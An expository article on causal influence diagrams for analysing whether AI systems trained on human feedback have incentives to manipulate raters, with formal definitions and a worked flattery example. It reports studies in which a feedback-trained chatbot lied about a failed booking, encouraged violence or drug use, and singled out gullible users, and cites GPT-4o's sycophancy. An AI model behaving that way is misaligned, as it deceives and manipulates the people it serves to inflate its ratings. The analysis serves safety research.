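# Causal influence diagram analysis of incentives to influence human feedback

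## Human feedback and the diagrams used to analyse it

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantities that measure its success, and other relevant features of the world. Its arrows represent causal influence. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of its environment an AI system has an incentive to influence, including the person who judges its work.

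Developers train chatbots, recommender systems and other AI products partly on human feedback such as ratings, likes and clicks. A system can get better feedback by serving a person well, or by changing the person so that they give higher ratings to answers that are no better than before, or worse. The feedback alone does not distinguish these two cases, but a diagram can, by giving the person's state of mind its own node.

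*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state because this produces more likes. There is now experimental evidence of something similar in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, modelled on therapy,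 users wanted encouragement for violence, theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved properly with everyone else.

Simulated users are weak evidence about how often real people give such feedback, though the 2% result means that they need not give it often. Some of the learned behaviours did not change the user. In the therapy setting, the user arrives already wanting approval, and the chatbot supplies it. The booking lie does change the user, by giving them a false belief that leads them to give a thumbs-up.

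Commercial developers have run into milder versions. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account from OpenAI added that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a model that predicts users' thumbs-up. The developers judged it unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a system trained on the prediction would learn to flatter. They also tend not to click it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the training would discourage such questions.

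### Rewards, reward models and policies

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do, given what it can observe. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. People can supply the reward directly, but they are slow and cost money, so developers often train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict how a person would judge an answer, and use it for most of the scoring. The predictions are rough. The last reward model in *CharacterFlywheel*'s accuracy table matched human preferences about 75% of the time on static chats and 65% on interactive ones.

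Because of that roughness, a system can score highly without influencing anyone. When the same developers optimised their twelfth version too aggressively, the reward model rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version had drifted towards answers that the reward model overrated, but the people whose judgments the reward model imitated had not changed. Influence on feedback is a different failure, and in one respect harder to notice, because the score can accurately record a judgment that the system has altered.

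### A rated answer

A small example illustrates most of the theory. An assistant answers a question and a person rates the answer. The assistant's decision, $D$, is whether to give a plain answer or a flattering one. The *human state*, $H$, is whether the rater is neutral or charmed after reading it. In general, the human state covers a person's preferences, beliefs, mood or judgment, as far as they affect the feedback. The rating, $U$, is the only thing the assistant's training rewards.

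On its own merits the plain answer is worth 7 points and the flattering one 5, because compliments take up room that information could have had. A charmed rater adds 4 points to whatever is in front of them. Only flattery charms. The possible ratings are then:

| | Neutral rater | Charmed rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 11 |
| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 |

A plain answer leaves the rater neutral and a flattering one charms the rater, so the only ratings that occur are 7 for the plain answer and 9 for the flattering one. The policy that maximises the rating is therefore to flatter, even though the flattering answer is 2 points worse in quality.

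The graph has three arrows. One runs from $D$ to $H$ (the answer affects the rater's mood), one from $H$ to $U$ (the mood affects the rating), and one from $D$ to $U$ (the quality of the answer affects the rating). The decision therefore affects the rating both directly, along $D \to U$, and through the rater's mood, along $D \to H \to U$.

Whoever analyses the diagram has to judge that the assistant should not gain the 4 extra points by this route, because the arithmetic does not distinguish them from points gained legitimately. A comedian also earns applause by changing the mood of the room, and nobody objects to that.

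### Interventions and counterfactuals

Asking what would happen if the rater's mood were different requires more than a graph. The standard tool is the *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Following Pearl, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a collection of four things, $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables that the model explains, here $D$, $H$ and $U$. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one further variable for each of these, which represents all the unmodelled factors that affect it. $F$ contains a function for each variable in $V$, which computes its value from its direct causes (its *parents* in the graph) and its own variable in $\mathcal{E}$. $P$ is a probability distribution over the variables in $\mathcal{E}$, which are independent of one another. All the randomness in the model comes from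 $\mathcal{E}$, so fixing the values of its variables determines the value of every variable in $V$.

For the rated answer the functions are

$$H = \begin{cases} \text{charmed} & \text{if } D = \text{flattering} \\ \text{neutral} & \text{if } D = \text{plain} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad U = q(D) + 4\cdot[H = \text{charmed}]$$

where $q(\text{plain}) = 7$, $q(\text{flattering}) = 5$, and the square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The unmodelled factors have no work to do yet. $D$ needs a function too; suppose for now that the assistant always flatters.

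An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This is different from observing that $X$ has the value $x$. For example, if we observe that a rater is charmed, we can infer that the answer was flattering. But if we charmed the rater ourselves by buying lunch, we can infer nothing about the answer from the rater's mood, because the lunch replaced its usual cause.

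The *potential response* $W_x$ of a variable $W$ is the value it takes after the intervention. For example, $H_{\text{plain}}$ is the mood the rater would have been in after a plain answer. This mood is neutral, even if the assistant actually flattered the rater.

A *nested counterfactual* puts one potential response inside another. $U_{H_d}$ is the rating the actual answer would get if the rater's mood were what it would have been under decision $d$. With an assistant that flatters, $U_{H_{\text{plain}}}$ is the rating of a flattering answer by a neutral rater, which is 5. The actual rating is 9, so the assistant gains 4 through the rater's mood. With an assistant that always answers plainly, $U_{H_{\text{flattering}}}$ is the rating of a plain answer by a flattered rater, which is 11. The ratings of 5 and 11 are in the two cells of the table that never occur in practice.

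*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) also uses nested counterfactuals, which it introduces with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the result students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Comparing this with the ordinary offline result isolates the effect through attendance. The formal definition of an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to control something, relies on the same kind of counterfactual.

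A table of probabilities for each node would be simpler than a function, but a counterfactual concerns the same rater on the same occasion, and probabilities do not settle it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a sprinkler and some grass, in an example adapted here with different proportions. The sprinkler is on half the time, at random. In the first model, 90% of lawns thrive only when watered and 10% thrive only when dry. In the second, 80% thrive only when watered, 10% always thrive and 10% never do. In both models, turning the sprinkler on yields a healthy lawn 90% of the time and turning it off yields one 10% of the time, so no experiment with the sprinkler can distinguish them. But if a lawn is healthy today, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 90% in the first model and 100% in the second. A structural causal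 model can answer such questions only because somebody has chosen its functions, and experiments cannot always show which choice is right.

### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Influence diagrams required fewer probability assessments, and they also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another. Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, then supplied an algorithm that computes the optimal policy for any well-formed diagram. In all this work, the reader of the diagram either makes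 the decision or advises the person who does. Everitt and colleagues instead use the diagrams to analyse machine-learning systems. The system is the decision-maker, the optimal policy is a prediction of what training will produce, and the reader wants to know whether the training objective is safe.

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. *Decision nodes*, usually squares, are the agent's choices. *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, are what the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are *structure nodes* (or *chance nodes*) and are drawn round. In the rated-answer example, $D$ is a square, $H$ is round and $U$ is a diamond.

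An arrow into a round node or a diamond represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, often dotted, which means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives a minimal example with all the parts: a state $S_1$, an action $A_1$, a later state $S_2$ and a reward $R_2$. The first state and the action influence the second state, which determines the reward, and an information link from $S_1$ to $A_1$ shows that the agent sees the first state before it acts.

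Because the diagram cannot contain cycles, each node must represent a variable at a particular time. $H$ is the rater's mood *after* reading the answer, so it cannot also represent something the assistant knew beforehand. The rater's earlier mood would need its own node. Everitt and colleagues' example of a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks likewise has separate nodes for the user's original opinions and the user's opinions after the posts have influenced them.

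An information link can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose that flattery charms only a share $p$ of raters, the susceptible ones, and leaves the rest neutral. (An unmodelled factor of $H$ can represent susceptibility.) An assistant that cannot tell raters apart gets an expected rating of $5 + 4p$ from flattery and 7 from a plain answer, so it should flatter only if more than half of raters are susceptible. If 2% are, flattering everyone has an expected rating of 5.08, and the optimal policy is to give everyone a plain answer. If susceptibility is instead a node with an information link to $D$, the optimal policy is to flatter exactly the susceptible raters, however few they are, which gives an average rating of 7.04 at 2%. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern in their therapy setting, where cues in the user's background served as the link.

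A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another. An arrow means only that direct influence is possible, since the function for the variable it points to may ignore that input. A diagram alone can therefore show that an agent has no reason to influence something, but not that it has one, as Everitt and colleagues stress in their work on reward tampering.

A positive answer requires numbers, which a *structural causal influence model* adds to the diagram. The model consists of a causal influence diagram $\mathcal{G}$, the unmodelled factors $\mathcal{E}$, their distribution $P$, and a function for every node except the decision $D$. It leaves out the function for $D$ because the analysis has to work out how the agent decides. A policy $\pi$ is a function for $D$ that takes what the agent observes, plus a random input that allows for randomised decisions, and returns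 a decision.

Once the policy fills this gap, every node has a function, and the resulting model $\mathcal{M}_\pi$ is an ordinary structural causal model in which the decision is a variable like any other. Interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals therefore apply without new definitions. For instance, one can ask what the rating would have been if this assistant's flattery had not charmed the rater. Because the answers depend on the policy, the definitions of incentives refer to *optimal policies*, those that maximise the expected total utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. In the rated answer example, the assistant observes nothing, so a policy is a probability $r$ of flattering. The expected rating is $7(1-r) + 9r = 7 + 2r$, so the optimal policy is $r = 1$.

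Causal influence diagrams differ from older influence diagrams in what their arrows mean. *Probabilistic Inference and Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1988) describes the arrows between uncertain quantities in the older diagrams as showing probabilistic dependence. That is enough to find the best decision. Carey points out that such a diagram shows what the decision causes, but not what would follow from changing anything else. If $H$ and $U$ were merely statistically dependent, we could not say what a neutral rater would have given the flattering answer, or trace the 4 points to the rater's mood.

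Using this analysis to predict behaviour requires assuming that training finds a policy close to optimal. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis can predict behaviour, though only imperfectly, without knowledge of how the agent works, provided the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. This condition may be easy to meet. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the training method found better-rated behaviour only by random sampling from a chatbot whose safety training discouraged harmful behaviour, yet harmful behaviour still emerged within a few iterations. A system can learn to exploit its raters without reasoning about them, as long as answers that happen to charm them get higher ratings and training makes such answers more frequent.

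## When an agent has reason to change what a person thinks

In the rated-answer example, the optimal assistant flatters the rater, and its effect on the rater's mood changes its rating by 4 points. Roughly, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* when a difference of this kind exists under every optimal policy. The control is "instrumental" because charming the rater is a means to higher ratings rather than part of the assistant's objective.

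### The definition

*Agent Incentives* gives the exact definition, for models with a single decision $D$. Write $c$ for the *decision context*, meaning the values of everything the agent observes before it decides. In the context $c$, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid c\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid c\,].$$

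The right-hand side is the agent's expected total utility in this context if it follows its policy. The left-hand side is its expected total utility if it makes the same decision but $X$ takes the value it would have had under the decision $d$. Everything downstream of $X$ adjusts to that value, and the unmodelled factors stay the same. If the two expectations differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its expected utility.

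In the rated-answer example, the assistant observes nothing, so there is only one context, and the only optimal policy is to flatter. If $d$ is the plain answer, the left-hand side is 5, the rating a neutral rater would give the flattering answer, and the right-hand side is 9. The two sides differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the rater's mood. If $d$ is the flattering answer instead, the mood keeps its actual value and both sides equal 9.

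So it matters which $d$ we use, and the formula does not specify this. The two sides cannot be required to differ for every $d$, because there is always an optimal policy that does not randomise. If $d$ is the decision that policy makes anyway, the two sides are equal, so no variable would ever have the incentive. An earlier version of the definition, which Carey and colleagues published under the name "control incentive", explicitly requires that for every optimal policy there exist a context with positive probability, and an alternative decision $d$, for which the two sides differ.

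The order of "every" and "exists" matters when policies tie. Suppose that charm adds only 2 points, so that both answers get 7. The two sides differ for an assistant that flatters only if $d$ is the plain answer (5 against 7), and for an assistant that answers plainly only if $d$ is the flattering answer (9 against 7), so no single $d$ works for both policies. Under the 2020 wording, $d$ can vary with the policy, so there is an incentive here. This seems right, since the rater's mood is worth 2 points whichever answer the assistant gives.

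Because the difference must hold for *all* optimal policies, a single optimal policy under which it disappears is enough to remove the incentive. Suppose the charm bonus is 4 again, and the assistant has a third option, an answer with a checkable proof, which gets 9 from any rater in any mood. Flattering everyone and always sending proofs now both get 9, so both are optimal. Under the proof policy, the rater's mood makes no difference, whatever $d$ is. The incentive is therefore absent, even though training might well find the flattery policy instead. Its absence in a particular model guarantees only that the agent *can* do equally well without relying on $X$.

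Contexts matter when the assistant can see something about the rater. Suppose again that flattery charms only susceptible raters, and that the assistant can tell which raters are susceptible. With a susceptible rater, the comparison is 5 against 9, as before. With any other rater, a plain answer is optimal, the mood would be neutral under either decision, and both sides of the comparison equal 7. The incentive is therefore present only with susceptible raters, much as the chatbot of Williams and colleagues misbehaved only with users it could recognise as gullible or dependent.

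Suppose only 2% of raters are susceptible to flattery and the assistant cannot see which ones. The optimal policy is then to answer everyone plainly, which earns a rating of 7. Flattery would charm the susceptible 2%. If raters were in the moods that flattery would produce but received a plain answer, their average rating would be $7 + 4 \times 0.02 = 7.08$. Because this differs from 7, the assistant has an incentive to influence the rater's mood under the definition, even though the optimal policy charms nobody.

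An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a person's state even if its optimal policy is to leave the person alone because the side effects of the available means of influence outweigh the benefit to its objective. *Agent Incentives* explains the definition with a hypothetical question: if the agent could choose its influence on $X$ separately from its decision's other effects, would the choice matter? Here it would, because the assistant would do better with charmed raters if it could charm them without giving a worse answer.

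### The natural indirect effect

Statisticians who study how one thing affects another through an intermediate variable use the same kind of comparison. In Pearl's terminology, the *natural indirect effect* of changing a decision from $d_0$ to $d_1$, through $X$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{d_0,\,X_{d_1}}] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{d_0}],$$

the change in utility when the decision stays at $d_0$ but $X$ moves to the value it would have had under $d_1$. It is "natural" because each individual gets the value of $X$ that $d_1$ would have produced in that individual, and the analyst does not impose one value on everybody.

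If we change the plain answer to the flattering one, the natural indirect effect through the rater's mood is $11 - 7 = 4$. The direct effect, with the mood held at neutral, is $5 - 7 = -2$. The total effect of flattery on the rating is $9 - 7 = 2$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because charm adds 4 points to either answer, but in general they need not. A developer who looked only at the total effect would see that flattery raises ratings by 2 points, but not that the answers got worse and the raters got more generous.

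Carey and colleagues point out that their definition is equivalent to saying that under every optimal policy, in some context, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through $X$. Because the effect is an average, influences on different people can cancel out. Suppose flattery changes every rater's mood, which leads half of them to mark the answer up by 4 points and the other half to mark it down by 4, and the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart. Suppose also that the flattering answer is worth 8 points on its own merits, so flattery is optimal. The changes in ratings cancel, both sides of the definition equal 8, and there is no incentive. This is a reasonable conclusion about the assistant's reasons, but the flattery still changes every rater's mood and rating.

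### Reading the incentive off the graph

All these calculations required numbers. A developer who is choosing a training objective usually has only a rough idea of the numbers, but may be able to draw the graph. The main theorem about instrumental control incentives says how much the graph can settle:

A causal influence diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $D$ to a utility node passes through $X$.

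A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The theorem therefore means that the criterion is *sound* (if there is no such path, no model with this graph has the incentive) and *complete* (if there is such a path, at least one model with this graph has it).

To prove soundness, suppose that no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Then either no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$, or none runs from $X$ to any utility node, because otherwise we could join the two paths at $X$.

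If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, then $D$ is not an ancestor of $X$. For fixed values $\varepsilon$ of all the unmodelled factors, the value of $X$ depends only on its own function and those of its ancestors. Replacing the function for $D$ with the constant $d$ therefore gives $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$, and the nested counterfactual leaves the utility unchanged.

If there is no directed path from $X$ to a utility node, then $\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$, including $X_d(\varepsilon)$. This holds even if the decision changes $X$.

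In both cases

$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon.$$

If two quantities agree for every setting of the unmodelled factors, their expectations agree in every context, and there is no incentive on $X$.

The argument does not assume that the policy is optimal, so the graphical result is stronger than a calculation that finds no incentive in one particular model. The option of sending a proof removed the incentive to influence the rater's mood, but another optimal policy still gained points through that mood. If the graph has no path through the rater's mood, no policy gains or loses points that way, including that of a half-trained system.

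To prove completeness, we take an arbitrary graph with a path $D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$ that includes $X$, and construct a model that has the incentive. Let all variables be binary, with values 0 and 1. Each node on the path after $D$ copies the one before it, and all other nodes are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Under the decision $d = 0$, $X$ would have been 0, the nodes after $X$ would have copied that value, and the utility would have been 0. Since the two utilities differ, the incentive is present.

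Applied to the graph of the rated answer, this construction produces a rater who is charmed by flattery and gives 1 when charmed and 0 when neutral, regardless of the answer's quality. The arrow from $D$ to $U$ is still in the graph, but the function for $U$ ignores this direct input. Such a rater need not be realistic. The construction shows only that the graph is consistent with one, so a rule based on the graph alone could not safely exclude the incentive.

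The graph alone can show that there is no incentive, but only if the path is missing. If there is a path, one has to look at the functions. For example, if the charm bonus were 0 points instead of 4, the rated-answer graph could stay the same, but there would be no incentive.

An agent can still change a person when the path is missing. If an automatic checker scores the assistant's answers and the rater's mood has no effect on the score, the arrow from $H$ to $U$ disappears and so does the incentive, but flattery still charms people. If the checker gives flattering answers higher scores, the optimal assistant will charm everyone who reads them. The charm is then a side effect, which the definition excludes by design. Carey introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, that also covers side effects.

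### Worth controlling but out of reach

Influence diagrams had a related notion decades earlier, the *value of control*, which goes back to Shachter's work in the 1980s. It measures how much better an agent could do if it were allowed to set a variable directly. Suppose the agent may replace the function for $X$ with any function $g$ of the same inputs, and write $\mathcal{U}_g$ for the total utility after the replacement. The value of control of $X$ is then the difference

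$$\max_{\pi,\,g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{g}\,] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,].$$

In the rated-answer example the best available rating is 9. An assistant that could set the rater's mood would charm the rater, give the plain answer and get 11, so the value of control is 2.

In an example from Carey, a player guesses how a fair coin landed without seeing it and gets one point for a correct guess. The player's expected score is half a point. A player who could make the coin always land heads would get the full point, so the value of control is 0.5. But the guess cannot affect the coin, so no path leads from the guess to the coin and there is no instrumental control incentive on the coin.

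This gap motivated the new concept. Carey and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for using "intervention incentive" to mean positive value of control. They object that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Almost everything that affects an agent's success is worth controlling in this sense, so the older definition is of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

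In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, restricted to what the agent is both able and willing to control. This is correct for graphs. A graph admits positive value of control on $X$ if a directed path runs from $X$ to a utility node after we delete the information links that an optimal policy can do without. Any directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility contains such a path, because none of the arrows after $X$ leads back into the decision.

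In a particular model, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive even when the value of control is 0. Suppose the flattering and plain answers are each worth 7 on their merits. The assistant flatters and gets 11, the highest rating in the model. Being able to set the rater's mood directly would add nothing, because flattery already produces the mood the assistant needs, so the value of control is 0. But 4 of the 11 points still come from the rater's mood, so the instrumental control incentive is present.

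A variable has value of control if the agent would gain by setting it directly. Informal summaries sometimes wrongly define an instrumental control incentive this way. The definition fails for the coin, which the player would gain by setting but cannot influence. It also fails for the last example, where the assistant would gain nothing by setting the variable directly because it already has all the influence it could use.

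### A recommender that maximises clicks

The standard application in this literature is a system that chooses which posts to show a user in order to maximise clicks. The diagram in *Agent Incentives* has five nodes. The user starts with *original opinions*, and the system uses a *model of the original opinions* to choose the *posts*. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's *influenced opinions*. The *clicks*, which are the utility, depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

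| Node | Path from the posts? | Path to the clicks? | Value of control possible? | Instrumental control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | They are the utility | Yes | Yes |

The system could benefit from different original opinions, since some users are easier to please than others, and from a more accurate model, which would help it choose posts. But it cannot change either, because both are settled before it acts. It can change the influenced opinions through the posts it shows. Carey and colleagues suggest one way this could help the system, which is that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The incentive to influence the clicks themselves is harmless, because the developers intended the system to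 get clicks by showing people posts they want to see.

The graph allows an incentive on the influenced opinions, but whether there is one depends on facts about users. Suppose the system can show ordinary posts, which get 40 clicks, or polarising posts, which get 50 clicks and make the user's opinions more extreme. In one version of this example, polarising posts appeal mainly to people whom such posts have already polarised. With the opinions ordinary posts produce, a user would click on polarising posts only 30 times instead of 50, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

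In another version, polarising posts attract attention, and everyone clicks on them 50 times whatever their opinions. Then both sides equal 50 and there is no incentive. The system behaves identically in both versions, with the same click counts and equally extreme users at the end. Carey mentions this possibility, that users would have preferred the persuasive content even before it changed them. To tell the versions apart, a developer would need to know how users click on polarising posts before such posts have affected them, and cannot learn that from the click totals of a running system.

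The incentive depends on the posts influencing opinions and on the influenced opinions affecting the objective. The developers can do little about the influence, but they choose the objective. They could, for example, reward the clicks predicted by the model of the user's *original* opinions. In the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this approach, one commenter observes that such designs work by drawing an arrow into the utility from a node that represents the past, which the choice of posts cannot affect.

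### Several variables and several decisions

Carey's thesis contains a longer version of *Agent Incentives*, prepared for a journal. It moves value of control to an appendix and adds a comparison with definitions of intention. The inequality that defines the instrumental control incentive is the same and still leaves $d$ unspecified, but it now applies to a *set* of variables $\mathbf{W}$ instead of the single variable $X$ in the 2021 version. Under the revised graphical criterion, the graph admits an incentive on $\mathbf{W}$ if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through at least one member of $\mathbf{W}$.

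Applying the definition to sets of variables closes a gap left by testing each variable separately. Suppose flattery both charms a rater and gives them the false belief that the answer comes from an expert. Either effect alone raises the rating from 5 to 9, and having both adds nothing further. If the rater's mood were neutral, the false belief would still keep the rating at 9, so under the old definition there is no incentive to influence the mood. There is also none to influence the belief, because the improved mood would keep the rating at 9 without it. Yet the assistant gains 4 points by changing the rater's state of mind. Testing mood and belief together reveals the incentive, because the rating would be 5 without either effect and is 9 with both.

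An analyst using numerical methods should therefore test all the variables in the human state together. Graphical analysis is less prone to this problem. The graph has a path through each of the two variables, so an analyst using it would not have ruled out an incentive to influence either one.

Most AI systems also make more than one decision, and the incentives at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock that opens only for the combination 9–9, with one decision for each digit. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, the position of the second dial determines whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that position at the second decision. If the agent sets the first digit to 8, the lock stays shut whatever happens next, and there is no such incentive. A chatbot in a long conversation could be in a similar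 position if flattering the user helps it only once the user trusts it.

One can therefore ask whether an incentive exists at a given decision under all optimal policies for the other decisions, under some optimal policy, under all policies, or under some policy. The last condition is the weakest, and the single-decision criterion can rule out even that. If we treat every other decision as an ordinary chance node and no directed path runs from the given decision through $X$ to the utility, then that decision has no instrumental control incentive on $X$ in any of the four senses.

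### Strength, direction and harm

The graphical criterion doesn't measure the strength of an incentive. A charm bonus of 0.01 points and one of 4 points have the same graph, and both satisfy the definition. A developer who wants to know which of two incentives matters more has to estimate their sizes, for example as natural indirect effects.

Even so, a tiny change in a score can determine whether an incentive exists under this definition. In the example where the agent can attach a proof, if the proof gets 8.99, flattery is the only optimal policy and there is an incentive worth 4 points. If the proof gets 9.01, sending proofs is the only optimal policy and the incentive is gone. A training process that finds only *nearly* optimal policies could produce flattery in either case, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a model with such a small margin.

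The criterion also leaves out the direction of the influence. The definition tests whether two expectations differ, and a path looks the same whether an agent has reason to excite a person, calm them or keep them exactly as they are. Carey gives an example of the last case. Some researchers propose to protect users' opinions by penalising a recommender for any difference between those opinions and what they would have been without its influence. The penalty makes the opinions matter to the recommender's utility, which creates an instrumental control incentive on them. The recommender then has reason to hold the opinions steady, if necessary against the efforts of political content creators.

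An instrumental control incentive is therefore not necessarily bad. In Carey and colleagues' example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online has such an incentive on attendance, because attendance affects test results. Nobody would call that manipulation. A tutor has one on a pupil's understanding, which is much closer to "changing what a person thinks", and we would worry about a tutor who lacked it. Which influences are acceptable depends on people and what they would agree to, and we cannot determine that from the graph or the functions.

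Whether there is an incentive also depends on what we count as the agent. Carey raises this difficulty for Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the total reward each decision will bring and then picks the decision with the highest estimate. Suppose the assistant has learned that plain answers bring 7 points and flattering ones 9. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises the rating, there is a path from its decision through the rater's mood to the rating, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the rater. We could also model only the component that picks the highest estimate. Its utility is the estimate, which depends directly on the decision. The rater's mood is not on any path between them, so the component has no instrumental control incentive on the rater, and charming them is a side effect.

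Both descriptions fit the same program, which flatters the same people under either one. The component that picks the highest estimate does not need to represent the rater's mood, because the 9 points already include the 4 for charm.

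## When an agent has reason to respond to what a person thinks

To flatter only susceptible raters, an assistant has to change their mood and know which raters are susceptible. The concept of an instrumental control incentive applies to changing their mood, and two other concepts apply to knowing who is susceptible. The *value of information* is how much an agent gains by observing something before it decides. A *response incentive* exists on a variable when every optimal policy lets that variable affect the decision.

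Suppose that half of all raters are susceptible to flattery. Susceptibility, $S$, gets its own node, with an arrow to the rater's mood $H$ and an information link to the decision $D$, because the assistant can observe it. The average ratings are then:

| Policy | Susceptible raters | Other raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers for everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flattery for everyone | 9 | 5 | 7 |
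| Flattery for susceptible raters only | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Any policy that ignores susceptibility averages 7, including one that flatters at random, so knowing who is susceptible is worth 1 point.

### What an observation is worth

In general, let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in the model $\mathcal{M}$. The value of information of $X$ is

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}),$$

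the best the agent can do with an information link from $X$ to its decision, minus the best it can do without one. $X$ must not be an effect of the decision, because the link would then create a cycle. The assistant can therefore value information about a rater's susceptibility, but not about the mood its answer is going to produce.

The value of the information depends on the share $p$ of raters who are susceptible. It is $2p$ points when $p$ is at most one half, and $2(1-p)$ points when $p$ is larger. The value is highest at one half, where a guess about a rater is least reliable. When $p$ is 2%, it is only 0.04 points.

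An agent acting alone never does worse with more information, since it can ignore it. But extra information can hurt an agent when other agents adapt their behavior. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious after learning that the agent is better informed. Similarly, raters who know that an assistant profiles them might start to distrust its compliments.

### What it means to respond

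Everitt and colleagues define responding with an intervention. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the unmodelled factors,

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A policy responds to $X$ if changing $X$ would change the decision in at least one situation. The policy stays fixed during this intervention, so the agent cannot retrain. $X$ has a response incentive if *all* optimal policies respond to it.

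Suppose a rater is not susceptible and gets a plain answer. If we made this rater susceptible and changed nothing else, an assistant with the optimal policy would flatter them instead. No other policy averages 8, so susceptibility has a response incentive.

A response incentive exists if the optimal policy responds in even one situation, however rare. When 2% of raters are susceptible, knowing which ones is worth almost nothing on average, yet the optimal policy still treats them differently. If the assistant cannot observe susceptibility or any sign of it, no policy can respond to it, even when half of raters are susceptible and the information would be worth a full point. Similarly, the lecturer in Carey and colleagues' example would want to know which students will be ill on the day but cannot find out in advance, so there is no response incentive on student illness.

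### Reading the incentive off the graph

The graphical test for a response incentive is longer than the one for control because influence only follows the arrows, while information can also run against them, as when we infer from wet grass that it rained. The rules for when information can pass between variables are known as *d-separation*.

A path between two nodes can follow arrows in either direction, and whether information passes along it depends on which nodes' values we know. Where the path has the form $A \to W \to B$ or $A \leftarrow W \to B$, information passes unless we know $W$. Where it has the form $A \to W \leftarrow B$, information passes only if we know $W$ or one of its effects. If the known nodes block every path between two nodes, they d-separate them, and the two nodes are independent given the known nodes in every model with that graph.

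Surprisingly, in $A \to W \leftarrow B$, observing $W$ can make $A$ informative about $B$. Suppose a user complains, either because the previous answer was bad or because they are having a bad day. We can't infer anything about their day from the quality of the answer alone. But once we have seen the complaint, learning that the answer was good makes a bad day more likely. An assistant trying to work out a user's mood can therefore benefit from an observation that would be useless by itself.

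The test for a response incentive on $X$ has three steps.

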